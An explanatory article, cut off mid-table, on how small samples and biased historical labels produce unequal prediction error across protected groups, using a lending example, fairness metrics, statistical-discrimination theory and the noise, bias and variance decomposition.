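# How unrepresentative data and biased historical labels make model uncertainty and error unequal across protected groups

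## What statistical bias, historical bias and model uncertainty mean

Machine-learning models make predictions about people from records of other people. Lenders use them to predict who will repay a loan, hospitals to predict who is ill, and courts to predict which defendants will be arrested again. A model can work worse for one group than another, often because of the records it was trained on. If they include too few members of a group, the model's estimates for that group are imprecise. Even when there are plenty of records, discrimination may have shaped what happened to the people in them or what someone wrote down about it. A model trained on such records may give precise estimates that are wrong.

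A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as sex or race, that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. The protected characteristics vary by country. Britain's Equality Act lists nine, including age, disability, race and sexual orientation. Sargeant and Magnusson analyse the Act in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2025).

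### How a model learns from past loans

A bank that wants to predict loan repayment has a record of each past borrower's features, such as income, debts and occupation. Each record also has a label, the outcome that the model must learn to predict, which here is whether the borrower repaid. The bank chooses a family of formulas that turn features into a probability. It also chooses a loss function, a rule that penalizes each prediction according to its distance from the label. A computer then searches the family for the formula with the smallest average penalty on the past loans, leaving out some that the bank keeps for testing. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives an example of a loan system that uses 600 of 1,000 past cases for training, 100 for choosing among candidate models and 300 for the final test.

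The bank wants a small penalty on future applicants, and the average penalty on past loans only estimates that. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that the formula that does best on the training data will normally differ from the one that would do best on the whole population.

Suppose the bank has made 10,000 past loans to members of group A and 100 to members of group B. It trains one model on all 10,100 loans and approves any applicant whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 0.5. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that real banks may also hold less data on people whom the financial system used to exclude, which makes predictions about them less confident.

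### Estimation error and two kinds of uncertainty

An applicant's true probability of repaying can be thought of as the share who would repay among all people like that applicant in every respect that matters to repayment. This is an idealisation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it is not very clear what a 50% chance of rain tomorrow means, and a borrower's chance raises the same puzzle. But without some such quantity there is nothing for an estimate to be wrong about. Sargeant and Magnusson define the estimation error for person *i* as

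ε_i = π̂_i − π_i,

the estimated probability minus the true one. If the model gives a member of group B a 0.45 chance of repaying and the true chance is 0.60, the error is −0.15, and the bank turns away somebody whom its own rule should have let through. An applicant with an estimate of 0.90 and a true chance of 0.75 has an error of the same size in the other direction, and gets the loan either way.

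A wrong probability estimate is different from a wrong prediction of the outcome. When the estimated and true probabilities of repayment are both 0.75, the estimation error is zero, yet one in four such borrowers will default. Because the bank observes defaults but never the true probability, it can count bad loans far more easily than it can measure estimation error.

The defaults in that example come from aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, which is the uncertainty in the outcome that remains even with the best possible model of the available features. A coin toss is the usual illustration. In lending, suppose that 400 past borrowers in group A had nearly the same file as a new applicant, and that 300 of them repaid. The bank can estimate fairly confidently that the applicant's chance of repaying is close to 0.75. It still cannot tell whether this applicant will repay, because that may depend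 on a redundancy or an illness that nobody could predict from the file.

Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which model is right, and more or better information could reduce it. Suppose that only four past borrowers in group B had a file like a new applicant's, and that three of them repaid. The estimate is again 0.75, but three repayments out of four could easily come from a true probability of 0.5 or 0.9. One more loan would move the estimate to 0.6 or 0.8, whereas in group A it would hardly change the estimate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best estimate while being very unsure of it for lack of data.

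*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) connects epistemic uncertainty to groups through the example of a model for diagnosing breast cancer. The disease is more common in older patients, so a dataset may contain few younger ones. The model may then make more errors on younger patients, and the shortage of data on them appears as epistemic uncertainty.

The two papers use "model uncertainty" for different things. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare three predictors: *f\** makes the best possible prediction from each file, *h\** is the best formula within the family the bank chose, and *ĥ* is the formula the bank gets from its 10,100 loans. If the bank allows only weighted sums of the features, and repayment does not follow a weighted sum, *h\** falls short of *f\**. They call this "model uncertainty". Because the data are limited, *ĥ* also falls short of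 *h\**, which they call "approximation uncertainty". Bhatt and colleagues use "model uncertainty" for doubt about a model's parameters, which is close to Hüllermeier and Waegeman's "approximation uncertainty", and "model specification uncertainty" for doubt about the family of formulas. Both papers class the two kinds of doubt as epistemic. A sense of "model uncertainty" that covers both suits the lending example best, since 100 loans leave the bank in doubt about the right family for group B as well as the right weights.

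The line between noise and model uncertainty is also less firm than the coin toss suggests, because noise depends on which features the bank records. If the bank starts to record rent payments, borrowers who looked identical may turn out to differ, and uncertainty that no number of extra loans could have removed goes away. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), a statistics paper, argues that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have no precise definition, because people disagree about what counts as knowledge and as reducible. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one such disagreement. As long as the bank uses only weighted sums, infinite data would not close the gap between *h\** and *f\**. One school therefore treats the gap as irreducible and hence aleatoric, while the other considers it reducible because a better family of formulas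 would close it.

This choice affects how much error is attributed to a model. Sargeant and Magnusson define a person's true probability using the true features, including those the bank does not record. Suppose a member of group B has repaid loans outside the banking system for years. The best possible estimate from the bank's file is 0.60, but with the full history it would be 0.80. Under Sargeant and Magnusson's definition, a model that estimates 0.60 has an estimation error of −0.20 for this person, even though the file doesn't allow a better estimate. Under a definition that uses only the recorded features, the same shortfall would count as noise.

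### Where bias enters the data

Researchers have classified the sources of bias in several ways, and their categories only partly overlap. In an early scheme from 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems in general by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society's institutions, habits and attitudes, technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology, and emergent bias appears only once people use the system.

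Suresh and Guttag instead sort by stage. They follow a model from data collection to use and find seven places where harm can enter. Three of these concern the data, and we can distinguish them with some notation. Let X and Y be the features and outcomes that the bank would ideally know for the whole population. A sampling step *s* selects some of these people, and two measuring steps, *r* and *t*, turn X and Y into the features and labels in the bank's files.

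Historical bias lies in X and Y themselves. It arises even with perfect sampling and measurement, if the world as it is or was leads to a model that does harm. Suresh and Guttag's earlier paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), gives the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women held 5% of Fortune 500 chief executive posts, so a search engine that showed 5% women would have been accurate, but whether it should show that figure can't be determined from the data.

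Representation bias comes from *s* or from the choice of population to sample. The bank might train its model on one city and use it in another, or might sample only an atypical part of group B. About 45% of the 1.2 million labelled pictures in ImageNet came from the United States, but only 1% came from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 study in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on certain subjects, such as bridegrooms, when the pictures came from Pakistan or India.

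Measurement bias lies in *r* and *t*. The bank cannot observe creditworthiness, so it uses a stand-in such as a credit score, which may track creditworthiness less well for one group than for another. In medicine, diagnoses stand in for diseases, so if doctors miss a condition more often in women, the records will show too few women who have it.

The other four sources arise after the data have been collected. Aggregation bias occurs when one formula covers groups for whom the same feature means different things. An irregular income, for example, might indicate financial trouble in group A but ordinary seasonal work in group B. Learning bias occurs when a training choice, such as compressing the model, widens the performance gap between common and rare cases. Evaluation bias comes from unsuitable tests. Only about 1% of the bank's loans went to group B, so on test data with the same mix,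 a model that was wrong about every member of B could still reach about 99% accuracy. Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose, such as using a loan-approval score to set interest rates.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, distinguish only two kinds of bias, statistical and societal. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or measurement error. Societal bias remains when the data are representative and accurate but record objectionable social structures. They acknowledge that the two can overlap. Where racist policing inflates arrests in a community, arrests are a faulty measure of crime, and the fault has a social cause. They add that even a perfect measure of crime would not be free of societal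 bias, because society also decides what to define as a crime.

The table applies both schemes to four things that could be true of group B's records.

| Group B's records | Suresh and Guttag | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A faithful sample, but B is a small minority | Representation bias | No mismatch, so no statistical bias |
| A sample from an untypical part of B | Representation bias | Statistical bias (sampling) |
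| Repaid loans entered as defaults more often than for A | Measurement bias | Statistical bias (measurement), and societal bias if prejudice is the cause |
| Accurate records of defaults that past discrimination helped to cause | Historical bias | Societal bias |

The schemes agree fairly well on the lower rows but disagree on the first. If group B makes up 1% of the population and 1% of the loans, the sample matches the population. Suresh and Guttag say that there is then no selection bias in the traditional statistical sense, but that representation bias can still occur because the model has less data on group B and is more uncertain there. "Under-representation" is a convenient word for having too few, or untypical, examples. It fits best under statistical bias in the broad sense, because the problem is how much can be inferred from the sample, and it would exist even if nobody had ever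 treated group B unjustly.

Researchers also use different terms for the effects of injustice. Suresh and Guttag suggest that Friedman and Nissenbaum's "preexisting bias" might correspond to their own "historical bias" where it describes stereotypes that datasets reflect. The two terms match only loosely. For example, the prejudice of a person who assigns labels is a preexisting attitude, but in the seven-part scheme it would be measurement bias because it enters when the person records the label.

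"Historical bias" is used broadly here to mean past injustice that reaches the model through the data even when the sampling is sound. This can happen in two ways. First, injustice can change the outcome itself. Suppose employers once shut members of group B out of well-paid jobs, and more of them defaulted on loans because they had less savings. The labels recording those defaults are correct. Second, injustice can change how outcomes are recorded. Suppose loan officers gave borrowers in group A a month's grace after a missed payment but immediately recorded borrowers in group B as defaulters. This is label bias, which means that the recorded labels differ from the true outcome more often, or in another direction, for one group. A model can reproduce either pattern very precisely, and whether the resulting error counts as model uncertainty is a separate question.

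Calling a difference historical bias requires a judgement about how the world ought to be. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which also calls it "social", "life" and "structural" bias, includes this judgement in its definition, under which a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic when "in principle it should not". An analyst who believes the groups are fundamentally alike will see bias in group B's higher default rate, while one who takes the observed difference at face value will see a legitimate reason for different decisions, and more loan records would not settle their disagreement.

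In statistics, "bias" has another meaning, older than the others. Mitchell and colleagues note that it is a property of an estimator, the procedure that turns data into an estimate, and not of the data itself. Suppose the bank repeatedly drew a fresh set of 100 loans to group B and retrained its model each time. If the predictions for one applicant averaged 0.55 when the best possible prediction was 0.65, the procedure would have an estimator bias of −0.10. The scatter of the predictions around 0.55 would be their variance. Estimator bias can arise without any discrimination, for example when a formula is too simple to fit the facts. A procedure with no estimator bias, if trained on the loan officers' unfair default records, would on average reproduce those records exactly.

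### Comparing the two groups

To compare how the bank treats the groups, suppose that 1,000 people from each apply for a loan, and that we know 800 in each group would repay and 200 would not. A real bank learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them.

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 | 80 | 60 | 140 |
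| Group B | 600 | 200 | 80 | 120 |

The definitions that follow are those of Mitchell and colleagues, who treat approval as the positive decision.

- The false positive rate is the share of people who would default whom the bank approves: 30% in group A (60 of 200) and 40% in group B (80 of 200).
- The false negative rate is the share of people who would repay whom the bank refuses: 10% in group A (80 of 800) and 25% in group B (200 of 800).
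- Statistical parity requires the same approval rate in every group, and the bank misses it by ten percentage points, with 78% approved in group A and 68% in group B.
- Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, so the gaps of 10 and 15 points both violate it.
- Calibration within groups requires scores to match repayment rates in each group, so that of 100 applicants with a score of 0.7 about 70 repay, and it fails if 80 of the 100 do so in group B.

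An error-rate gap is a difference between groups in overall error or in one of the error rates. Which rate matters most depends on whose interests are considered. Suresh and Guttag note that loan applicants may worry about false negatives, while lenders care more about false positives. In criminal justice these concerns are reversed, because a "positive" is usually a prediction of high risk, and a false positive can deprive an innocent person of their liberty.

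These measures can also conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants with no later arrest, black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants with higher-risk ratings were about equally likely to be arrested again whatever their race. Mitchell and colleagues explain why both sides could be right about the numbers. A score that is calibrated within groups cannot also have the same average in each group among people with the same outcome, unless the groups have equal rates of the outcome or the predictions are perfect. If 80% of applicants in group A would repay and 60% in group B, a bank with imperfect predictions could not meet both conditions.

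With equal repayment rates, as in the table, that obstacle disappears, so group B's extra errors must have another cause. Scarce data are an obvious possibility. Mitchell and colleagues observe that a flexible model with enough representative, well-measured data can come close to calibration within groups without any special effort at fairness, but 100 loans may well be too few.

Error rates and calibration depend on outcomes, and in practice the bank has to use the recorded outcomes. If its officers would have recorded a reliable borrower from group B as a defaulter, refusing that person counts as a correct decision, and the measured false negative rate for group B is too low. Statistical parity needs no outcome data, which Mitchell and colleagues give as one reason to consider it when measurement error is greater for one group.

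## Why a group with few examples gets less reliable predictions

Suppose that the bank ignores everything about its applicants except their group, and that borrowers in both groups truly repay 55% of the time. The bank should then lend to everyone, since 0.55 is above its threshold of 0.5. But it doesn't know the true rate, so it uses the share of past borrowers who repaid. In a random sample of *n* loans, that share has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the true rate) of

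√(0.55 × 0.45 / *n*),

which is about 0.05 for group B's 100 loans and 0.005 for group A's 10,000. Group B's estimate falls below 0.5 in about 13% of samples. Group A's estimate would have to be ten standard errors too low, which almost never happens.

Both estimates would average 0.55 over many samples, so neither has estimator bias. But the bank has only one sample. If that sample is one of the unlucky 13%, the bank turns away every applicant in group B, including the majority who would have repaid.

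The error can also go the other way. If the true rate were 45%, the bank should refuse everyone in group B. But in about 18% of samples, at least 50 of the 100 borrowers from the group would have repaid, and the bank would lend to the whole group. This is more than 13% because the bank approves at exactly 0.5. Variance alone therefore causes both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, so it makes the bank's treatment of group B erratic, but consistently worse treatment would need another cause.

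### How caution and shrinkage turn variance into a disadvantage

A cautious lending rule can put a group with few examples at a disadvantage. Suppose the bank lends to a group only if the group's estimated repayment rate minus one standard error is at least 0.5. This changes nothing for group A, because its standard error is tiny. But group B now needs 55 repayments out of 100 instead of 50, so if it truly repays 55% of the time, it fails the test in almost half of samples.

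Another is shrinkage, a standard statistical technique that pulls estimates from small samples towards an average. The bank might use

estimate = *n*/(*n* + 100) × (share who repaid) + 100/(*n* + 100) × (average),

where the average comes from, say, an older set of loans. Group A's own record gets 99% of the weight, but group B's gets only half. If the older loans had a repayment rate of 0.40, group B's estimate would average 0.475, and the bank would usually refuse the whole group.

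| How the bank decides | Refuses group B when the true rate is 55% | Approves group B when the true rate is 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 13% | 18% |
| Estimate minus one standard error | 46% | 3% |
| Estimate pulled halfway towards 0.40 | 82% | 0.2% |

The bank almost always decides correctly for group A under all three rules. For group B, the second and third rules nearly eliminate wrong approvals but cause many more wrong refusals.

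Shrinkage is often a good idea because it reduces variance in exchange for some estimator bias. If the average had been 0.55, group B's true rate, wrong refusals would have fallen from 13% to about 2%. If it had been 0.70, the bank would have lent to group B almost regardless of the true rate. So whether shrinkage helps or harms a small group depends on how well the average describes that group, and the group has too few records to determine this.

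### Noisier signals in the economics of hiring

Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring, called statistical discrimination, since the 1970s. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes it as using a visible characteristic, such as race or sex, as a proxy for something the decision-maker can't see. An employer can do this without hostility towards the group. Edmund Phelps published one of the founding models in 1972, and *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) restated and criticised it.

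In their version, an employer wants to know a worker's skill *q* but sees only a test score *y* = *q* + *u*, where *u* is random error. The employer's best estimate is

q̂ = (1 − γ)α + γ*y*,

where α is the average skill in the worker's group and γ, the reliability of the test, is Var(*q*) / (Var(*q*) + Var(*u*)). The less reliable the test, the closer the estimate lies to the group average.

Suppose skill in both groups has an average of 50 and a variance of 100, but the test error has a variance of 25 in group A and 100 in group B. Reliability is then 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. A worker who scores 70 gets a skill estimate of 66 in group A and 60 in group B. At a score of 30, the estimates are 34 and 40, so the weak candidate from group B benefits. If employers pay everyone their estimated skill, the two groups earn the same on average. Aigner and Cain conclude that a noisier test alone doesn't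 produce economic discrimination, which they define as a group's average pay being out of proportion to its average productivity.

Phelps mostly assumed that the test was more reliable for black workers and that their average skill was lower. Aigner and Cain found the first assumption unappealing because research had shown that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used in US college admissions, predicted college grades less reliably for black students. They also thought it odd to assume unequal average skill in a theory of why equally skilled people get unequal pay.

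They describe two ways in which a noisier test can lower a group's average pay. The first is risk aversion. If employers dislike uncertainty, they will pay the estimated skill minus a discount proportional to the variance that remains after the test, Var(*q*)(1 − γ). In the example, that variance is 20 for group A and 50 for group B. Each group's discount is the same at every score, and group B's is larger, so group B earns less on average.

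The second is a high cut-off. If the employer hires only people with an estimated skill of at least 60, a candidate from group A needs a score of 62.5 and a candidate from group B needs 70. About 13% of group A and 8% of group B pass, although about 16% of each group have a true skill of 60 or more. Fang and Moro report a 1996 model by Cornell and Welch in which this effect grows with the number of candidates per job, and the probability that every job goes to the group with the clearer signals approaches one.

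The effect reverses when the cut-off is low. If the employer hired anyone with an estimated skill of at least 40, about 92% of group B and 87% of group A would pass. Similarly, noisy credit files lower a group's approval rate when a bank approves only exceptional applicants, and can raise it when the bank approves most people.

Aigner and Cain doubted that these theories explain much of the discrimination in real labour markets. Black workers were earning perhaps 10 to 30% less than white workers with the same schooling, a gap that seemed too large for risk aversion to explain. Large firms can spread the risk over many workers, less cautious employers should bid up the wages of an underpaid group, and a large discount would give someone a reason to develop a better test. The argument about spreading risk is weaker for a bank with only 100 loans to learn from. Defaults caused by individual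 bad luck average out over many loans, but if the bank has overestimated group B's repayment rate, that error affects all its loans to group B and doesn't average out.

In a 1983 extension by Lundberg and Startz, also described in Fang and Moro's survey, workers decide how much to invest in their skills before they look for work. Workers gain less from skill when the test that measures it is noisy, so the group that faces the noisy test invests less and ends up with lower average skill. This difference in skill is real, so even perfectly accurate records would show it.

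In these models, unlike in the lending example, more data would not improve predictions. Phelps's employer already knows each group's average and variances exactly, so only a better test would help. In machine-learning terms, the employer's problem is noise, while the bank's trouble with group B comes from model uncertainty, which data from more loans would reduce.

### Splitting the gap into noise, estimator bias and variance

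Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into noise, estimator bias and variance. Estimator bias is again the distance between the typical prediction and the best possible one, and variance is the scatter of predictions around the typical one. The typical prediction is the average across models trained on many different samples if the models estimate probabilities, or the most common prediction if they only output yes or no.

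Chen and colleagues average each quantity over the members of group *a* and prove that the group's expected error is

error_a = N_a + B_a + V_a,

so the expected gap between groups 0 and 1 is

gap = |(N_0 − N_1) + (B_0 − B_1) + (V_0 − V_1)|.

Suppose that every applicant has a 0.65 chance of repaying. Across samples, the bank's estimates average 0.55 for group B, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.65 for group A, with almost no scatter. Group B's expected squared error is 0.24, the sum of noise (0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275), squared estimator bias (0.10² = 0.01) and variance (0.05² = 0.0025). Group A's is about 0.2275, all of it noise. Estimator bias therefore accounts for four-fifths of the 0.0125 gap between the groups. Differences in noise, bias and variance can also cancel out, so a gap of zero doesn't prove that the model serves both groups equally well.

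Each term has its own remedy.

| Term that is larger for one group | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The recorded features predict the outcome less well in that group | Measure more features |
| Estimator bias | The chosen family of models cannot fit both groups well | Use a more flexible or better-suited family |
| Variance | The group has few examples or widely varying features, and the model is flexible | Collect more training examples |

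Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can have an expected gap of zero only if it gets more information or has more estimator bias or variance than the best possible model. Many methods for making models fairer increase estimator bias or variance, equalising error rates by making predictions worse for the group that had the better ones. Chen and colleagues think this makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible one and nobody can measure anything further.

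For yes-or-no predictions, the formula is more complicated because variance increases error only where the typical prediction is the best one. Where it isn't, a model that departs from the typical prediction makes the best one, so the formula subtracts the variance. Both cases appear in the first table. Without shrinkage, the typical decision for a group that repays 55% of the time is to approve, and the 13% of samples that lead to refusal add to the error. With shrinkage towards 0.40, the typical decision is to refuse, and the 18% of samples that lead to approval reduce the error. The noise term is also multiplied by a weight that depends on how often the models match the best prediction, so it isn't quite independent of the model.

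The size of the gap also depends on which error rate is measured. If the bank refuses everyone in group B in 13% of samples, its expected false negative rate is 13% for B and almost zero for A. Its expected false positive rate is 87% for B and 100% for A, because a bank that lends to everyone also lends to everyone who will default. Overall error is only 1.3 percentage points higher for B, at 46.3% against 45%, because nearly half of the people refused when the bank rejects the whole group would have defaulted, and refusing them is correct.

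Variance is easier to measure than the other two terms, because a bank can estimate it by retraining its model on resampled versions of its own records. Noise and estimator bias are hard to tell apart when each file has many features, and Chen and colleagues note that no method is guaranteed to find the noise level without further assumptions about the data. The formula also treats the recorded labels as correct, and their analysis doesn't cover historical bias in labels.

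Later papers use the same terms for different things. *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applies the decomposition to training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data, where the algorithm has to predict the missing labels and its errors add noise. *FairTree* (2026) presents an auditing tool for finding subgroups with unusual bias or variance, but its "variance" is the spread of one model's errors within a subgroup. A high value could come from noise, so it would not show that more data would help.

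### How a shared model can fail a minority

Estimator bias may seem to have little to do with the size of a group, but in a shared model the two are closely connected. Suppose that borrowers with a regular income repay 65% of the time in both groups. In group A an irregular income lowers the rate to 45%, while in group B, where seasonal work is common, it makes no difference. If the same share of each group has an irregular income and the model doesn't consider group membership, its estimate for these borrowers will be

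(10,000 × 0.45 + 100 × 0.65) / 10,100 ≈ 0.452.

The bank therefore refuses seasonal workers in group B who have a 65% chance of repaying. A hundred times as many loans in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but leave it at 0.452. The error arises because training minimises the average penalty, and group B contributes very little to that average.

Training a separate model for each group would leave group B's model with only 100 loans to learn from. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that separate models raised error rates for both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's data. The law may also forbid separate models. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) note in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that people commonly read the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding lenders to use different models for different groups.

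Fallah and colleagues study what happens when two groups must share one linear model. The designer chooses how much weight each group's errors should get, which defines an ideal compromise between the groups, and then has to estimate that compromise from limited data. If the designer already knows how the features vary in each group, they show that estimation adds

Tr(Σ_g M)

to the expected squared error of group *g*. Here M describes the likely errors in the model's weights, which both groups share, and Σ_g describes how widely the features vary within group *g*. A mistake in the weight on debt, for instance, does more harm in a group whose debts vary a lot.

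This result means that a group with fewer examples doesn't always have a larger added error. If the features vary in the same way in both groups, the expected added error is the same for both, even if one group supplied 100 loans and the other 10,000. Equal numbers of loans also don't guarantee equal added error. These expected errors are averages over many possible datasets. In any one large dataset, each group has close to an even chance of getting a lower error than the ideal compromise would have given it, while the other group gets a higher one. If the designer also has to estimate how the features vary, this adds a further error that grows with the difference between the groups' true formulas.

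Training can add to the problem. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights in small steps that reduce the average penalty. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *When majority rules, minority loses* that when one group dominates the penalty, nearly every step that improves the overall fit also improves the fit to the majority. The model can come close to one trained on the majority alone, and then needs much more training to learn how the minority differs.

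In a test on Adult, a census dataset of American adults, high-income women made up 3% of the training set. The model took about five times as long to reach 90% accuracy on these women as it did overall. Part of that delay is unrelated to sex, because the minority group was defined by income as well as sex, and high incomes are rare in the data. In the same study's image experiments, larger networks had shorter delays but didn't eliminate them.

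Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, but Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) give reasons for caution in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. In the simplified models they analyse, training one shared model instead of a separate one for each group can widen the error gap between two groups, even when the groups are the same size. Stopping training early sometimes narrows the gap, and adding parameters doesn't always help. Bachoc and colleagues mostly track accuracy on the training data, which tends to improve with more training, whereas Subramonian and colleagues study error on new cases, which can get worse if the model starts to fit chance patterns in the sample.

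### Three studies of where the gaps come from

In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues applied the decomposition to three datasets. They trained models on random subsets of increasing size, usually 50 times per size, and tracked each group's error. The resulting graph is a learning curve. They assumed that each curve eventually follows a power law,

error_a(*n*) = α_a *n*^(−β_a) + δ_a,

in which the first part shrinks as data accumulate. The constant δ_a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and combines noise with any estimator bias that more data can't remove.

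The first study used the Adult data to predict whether each of 32,561 people, about a third of them women, earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it did not use sex as a feature. It missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. These figures have margins of error of 6.4 and 2.6 points, so the difference in a single test could be due to chance. The false positive rates were 3.3% for women and 11.1% for men.

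The false-negative gap between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The new examples had the same mix of men and women as the old ones, so the gap shrank without any special effort to find women. But extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data still gives a false-negative gap of about 0.04 and a false-positive gap of about 0.08. Variance evidently explained part of the gap at small sample sizes, and noise or estimator bias would have to explain the rest.

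Chen and colleagues found some evidence of unequal noise. By one method, the lowest achievable error was 10 to 19% for men and 4 to 7% for women. The gap in missed high earners was wider among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, than in other occupations, where it missed 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, a more detailed breakdown of managerial jobs might help more than extra records.

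The second study used logistic regression to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The data were notes that staff at a Boston hospital wrote about 25,879 adults during their first 48 hours in the unit. The model adds up weighted word frequencies and converts the total into a probability. About 71% of patients described themselves as White, 15% as Other, 9% as Black, 3% as Hispanic and 2% as Asian.

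The model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients, one of the smallest groups, rather than for White patients, the largest, so sample size alone did not determine accuracy. Error was highest for patients in the Other category. Death rates may explain part of this gap. Only 10.3% of Hispanic patients died, compared with 18.4% in the Other category, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be wrong less often for Hispanic patients. But death rates can't be the whole explanation, because 10.9% of Black patients died, close to the rate for Hispanic patients, and the model's error for the two groups was very different.

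More data reduced the error for every group and narrowed some of the gaps. But among patients whose notes mentioned cancer, error rates ranged from 12 to 30% across the groups, and Chen and colleagues estimated that data from more patients would not help. They recommended collecting other information, such as laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

In the third study, Chen and colleagues predicted the star ratings of 13,244 book reviews from their text. They grouped the reviews by the sex of the book's author, and only 18% were of books by women. The average rating was about 4.09 for both groups, but the mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The gap persisted as the whole dataset grew. Using fitted curves, they estimated that the error with unlimited data would be 0.0013 for women's books and 0.0011 for men's, so they attributed the gap to estimator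 bias and variance. A further test, in which they added only reviews of women's books, supported the idea that collecting more of these reviews could close the gap.

### How far to trust a learning curve

The book-review forecast shows how much these conclusions depend on extrapolation. An error of 0.001 would mean that a review's text determines its rating almost perfectly, and it is about 200 times smaller than the lowest error the random forest achieved. Chen and colleagues show, using artificial data with a known noise level, that δ_a is hard to estimate from samples of practical size. They also show that two power-law curves can cross twice, so a shrinking gap may reverse, then reverse again, as more data arrive.

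Real curves don't always follow a power law either. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) compiled learning curves for many common methods on 265 datasets. In about 14% of the curves, error at some point rose significantly with more data or failed to show steadily diminishing returns, and standard formulas extrapolated these curves less well. Random forests and logistic regression, the methods behind Chen and colleagues' forecasts, were among the methods with fewer such curves, at 3.0% and 5.3%. But Yan and colleagues measured error over whole datasets, and curves for small groups are likely to be rougher. *Slice Tuner* (2020) uses a separate curve for each part of a dataset to decide what data to collect, and it treats unreliable curves for small parts as a central difficulty. New examples may be noisy or come from only one part of the group.

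Learning curves for each group can be informative even without extrapolation. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models to predict depression from people's posts, using equal numbers of people from each demographic group and gradually increasing the total. Error rates stayed higher for people of colour than for white users despite the equal numbers, so a shortage of data could not have been the only cause. When the data for a smaller group ran out, the researchers kept adding data from the other groups, and predictions for the smaller group continued to improve.

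## When adding data from a group reduces its errors

Suppose the bank had made 400 loans to group B instead of 100. If people in both groups repay for the same reasons, the model would already have learned most of what it needs from the 10,000 loans to group A, and the 300 extra loans would improve its predictions for B only slightly. If the reasons differ, the model can learn how they differ only from loans to B, so the extra loans would help more.

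### A scaling law with two sample sizes

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, cover both possibilities with one formula. A group's loss, meaning its average penalty on new cases, is approximately

loss_g = σ_g² n_g^(−p_g) + τ_g² n^(−q_g) + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples from group *g* and n is the number from all groups together. The exponent p_g determines how fast the loss falls as the group's own examples accumulate, and q_g how fast it falls as the whole dataset grows. With an exponent of 0.5, four times as many examples halve the term, but with an exponent of 0.1 they reduce it by only 13%. The constants σ_g and τ_g set the size of each term, and δ_g is the loss that would remain with unlimited data.

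If the bank trained a separate model for each group, the term in n would disappear, because loans to A could not affect the model for B. If group membership made no difference to repayment, and the model family reflected this, the term in n_g would disappear instead.

Most cases lie in between. Rolf and colleagues work through a linear model in which the features have the same weights in both groups but each group has its own baseline. With *d* features and noise of variance *s*², the expected squared error for group *g* is

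*s*²(1 + 1/n_g + O(*d*/n)),

where the last term is roughly proportional to *d*/n. Every loan helps to estimate the weights, but only a group's own loans help to estimate its baseline. With 100 loans to group B, uncertainty about the baseline adds about 1% to the error that noise alone would cause. With 400 loans it would add 0.25%. The estimates of the weights would hardly improve, because the total would rise only from 10,100 to 10,400.

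The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget of training examples among groups. If the constants σ_g and the exponents are the same for every group, the training set that minimises the average loss over the whole population includes a larger share of a small minority than the population does. If p is 1, as in the baseline example, a group that makes up 1% of the population should supply about 9% of the training examples. Oversampling the small group improves even the overall average because an extra example reduces the loss much more in that group.

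### Where other groups' data help

To fit the formula to real data, Rolf and colleagues trained models on many subsets of five datasets, varying the mix of groups and the total size. The table gives the fitted exponents. A dash means the term for total size was practically zero.

| Task | Group | Exponent for own examples (p) | Exponent for total (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the subject of a photo move by air or land? | Animals | 0.47 | – |
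| | Vehicles | 0.54 | – |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Patients aged 55 or over | 0.20 | – |
| | Patients under 55 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
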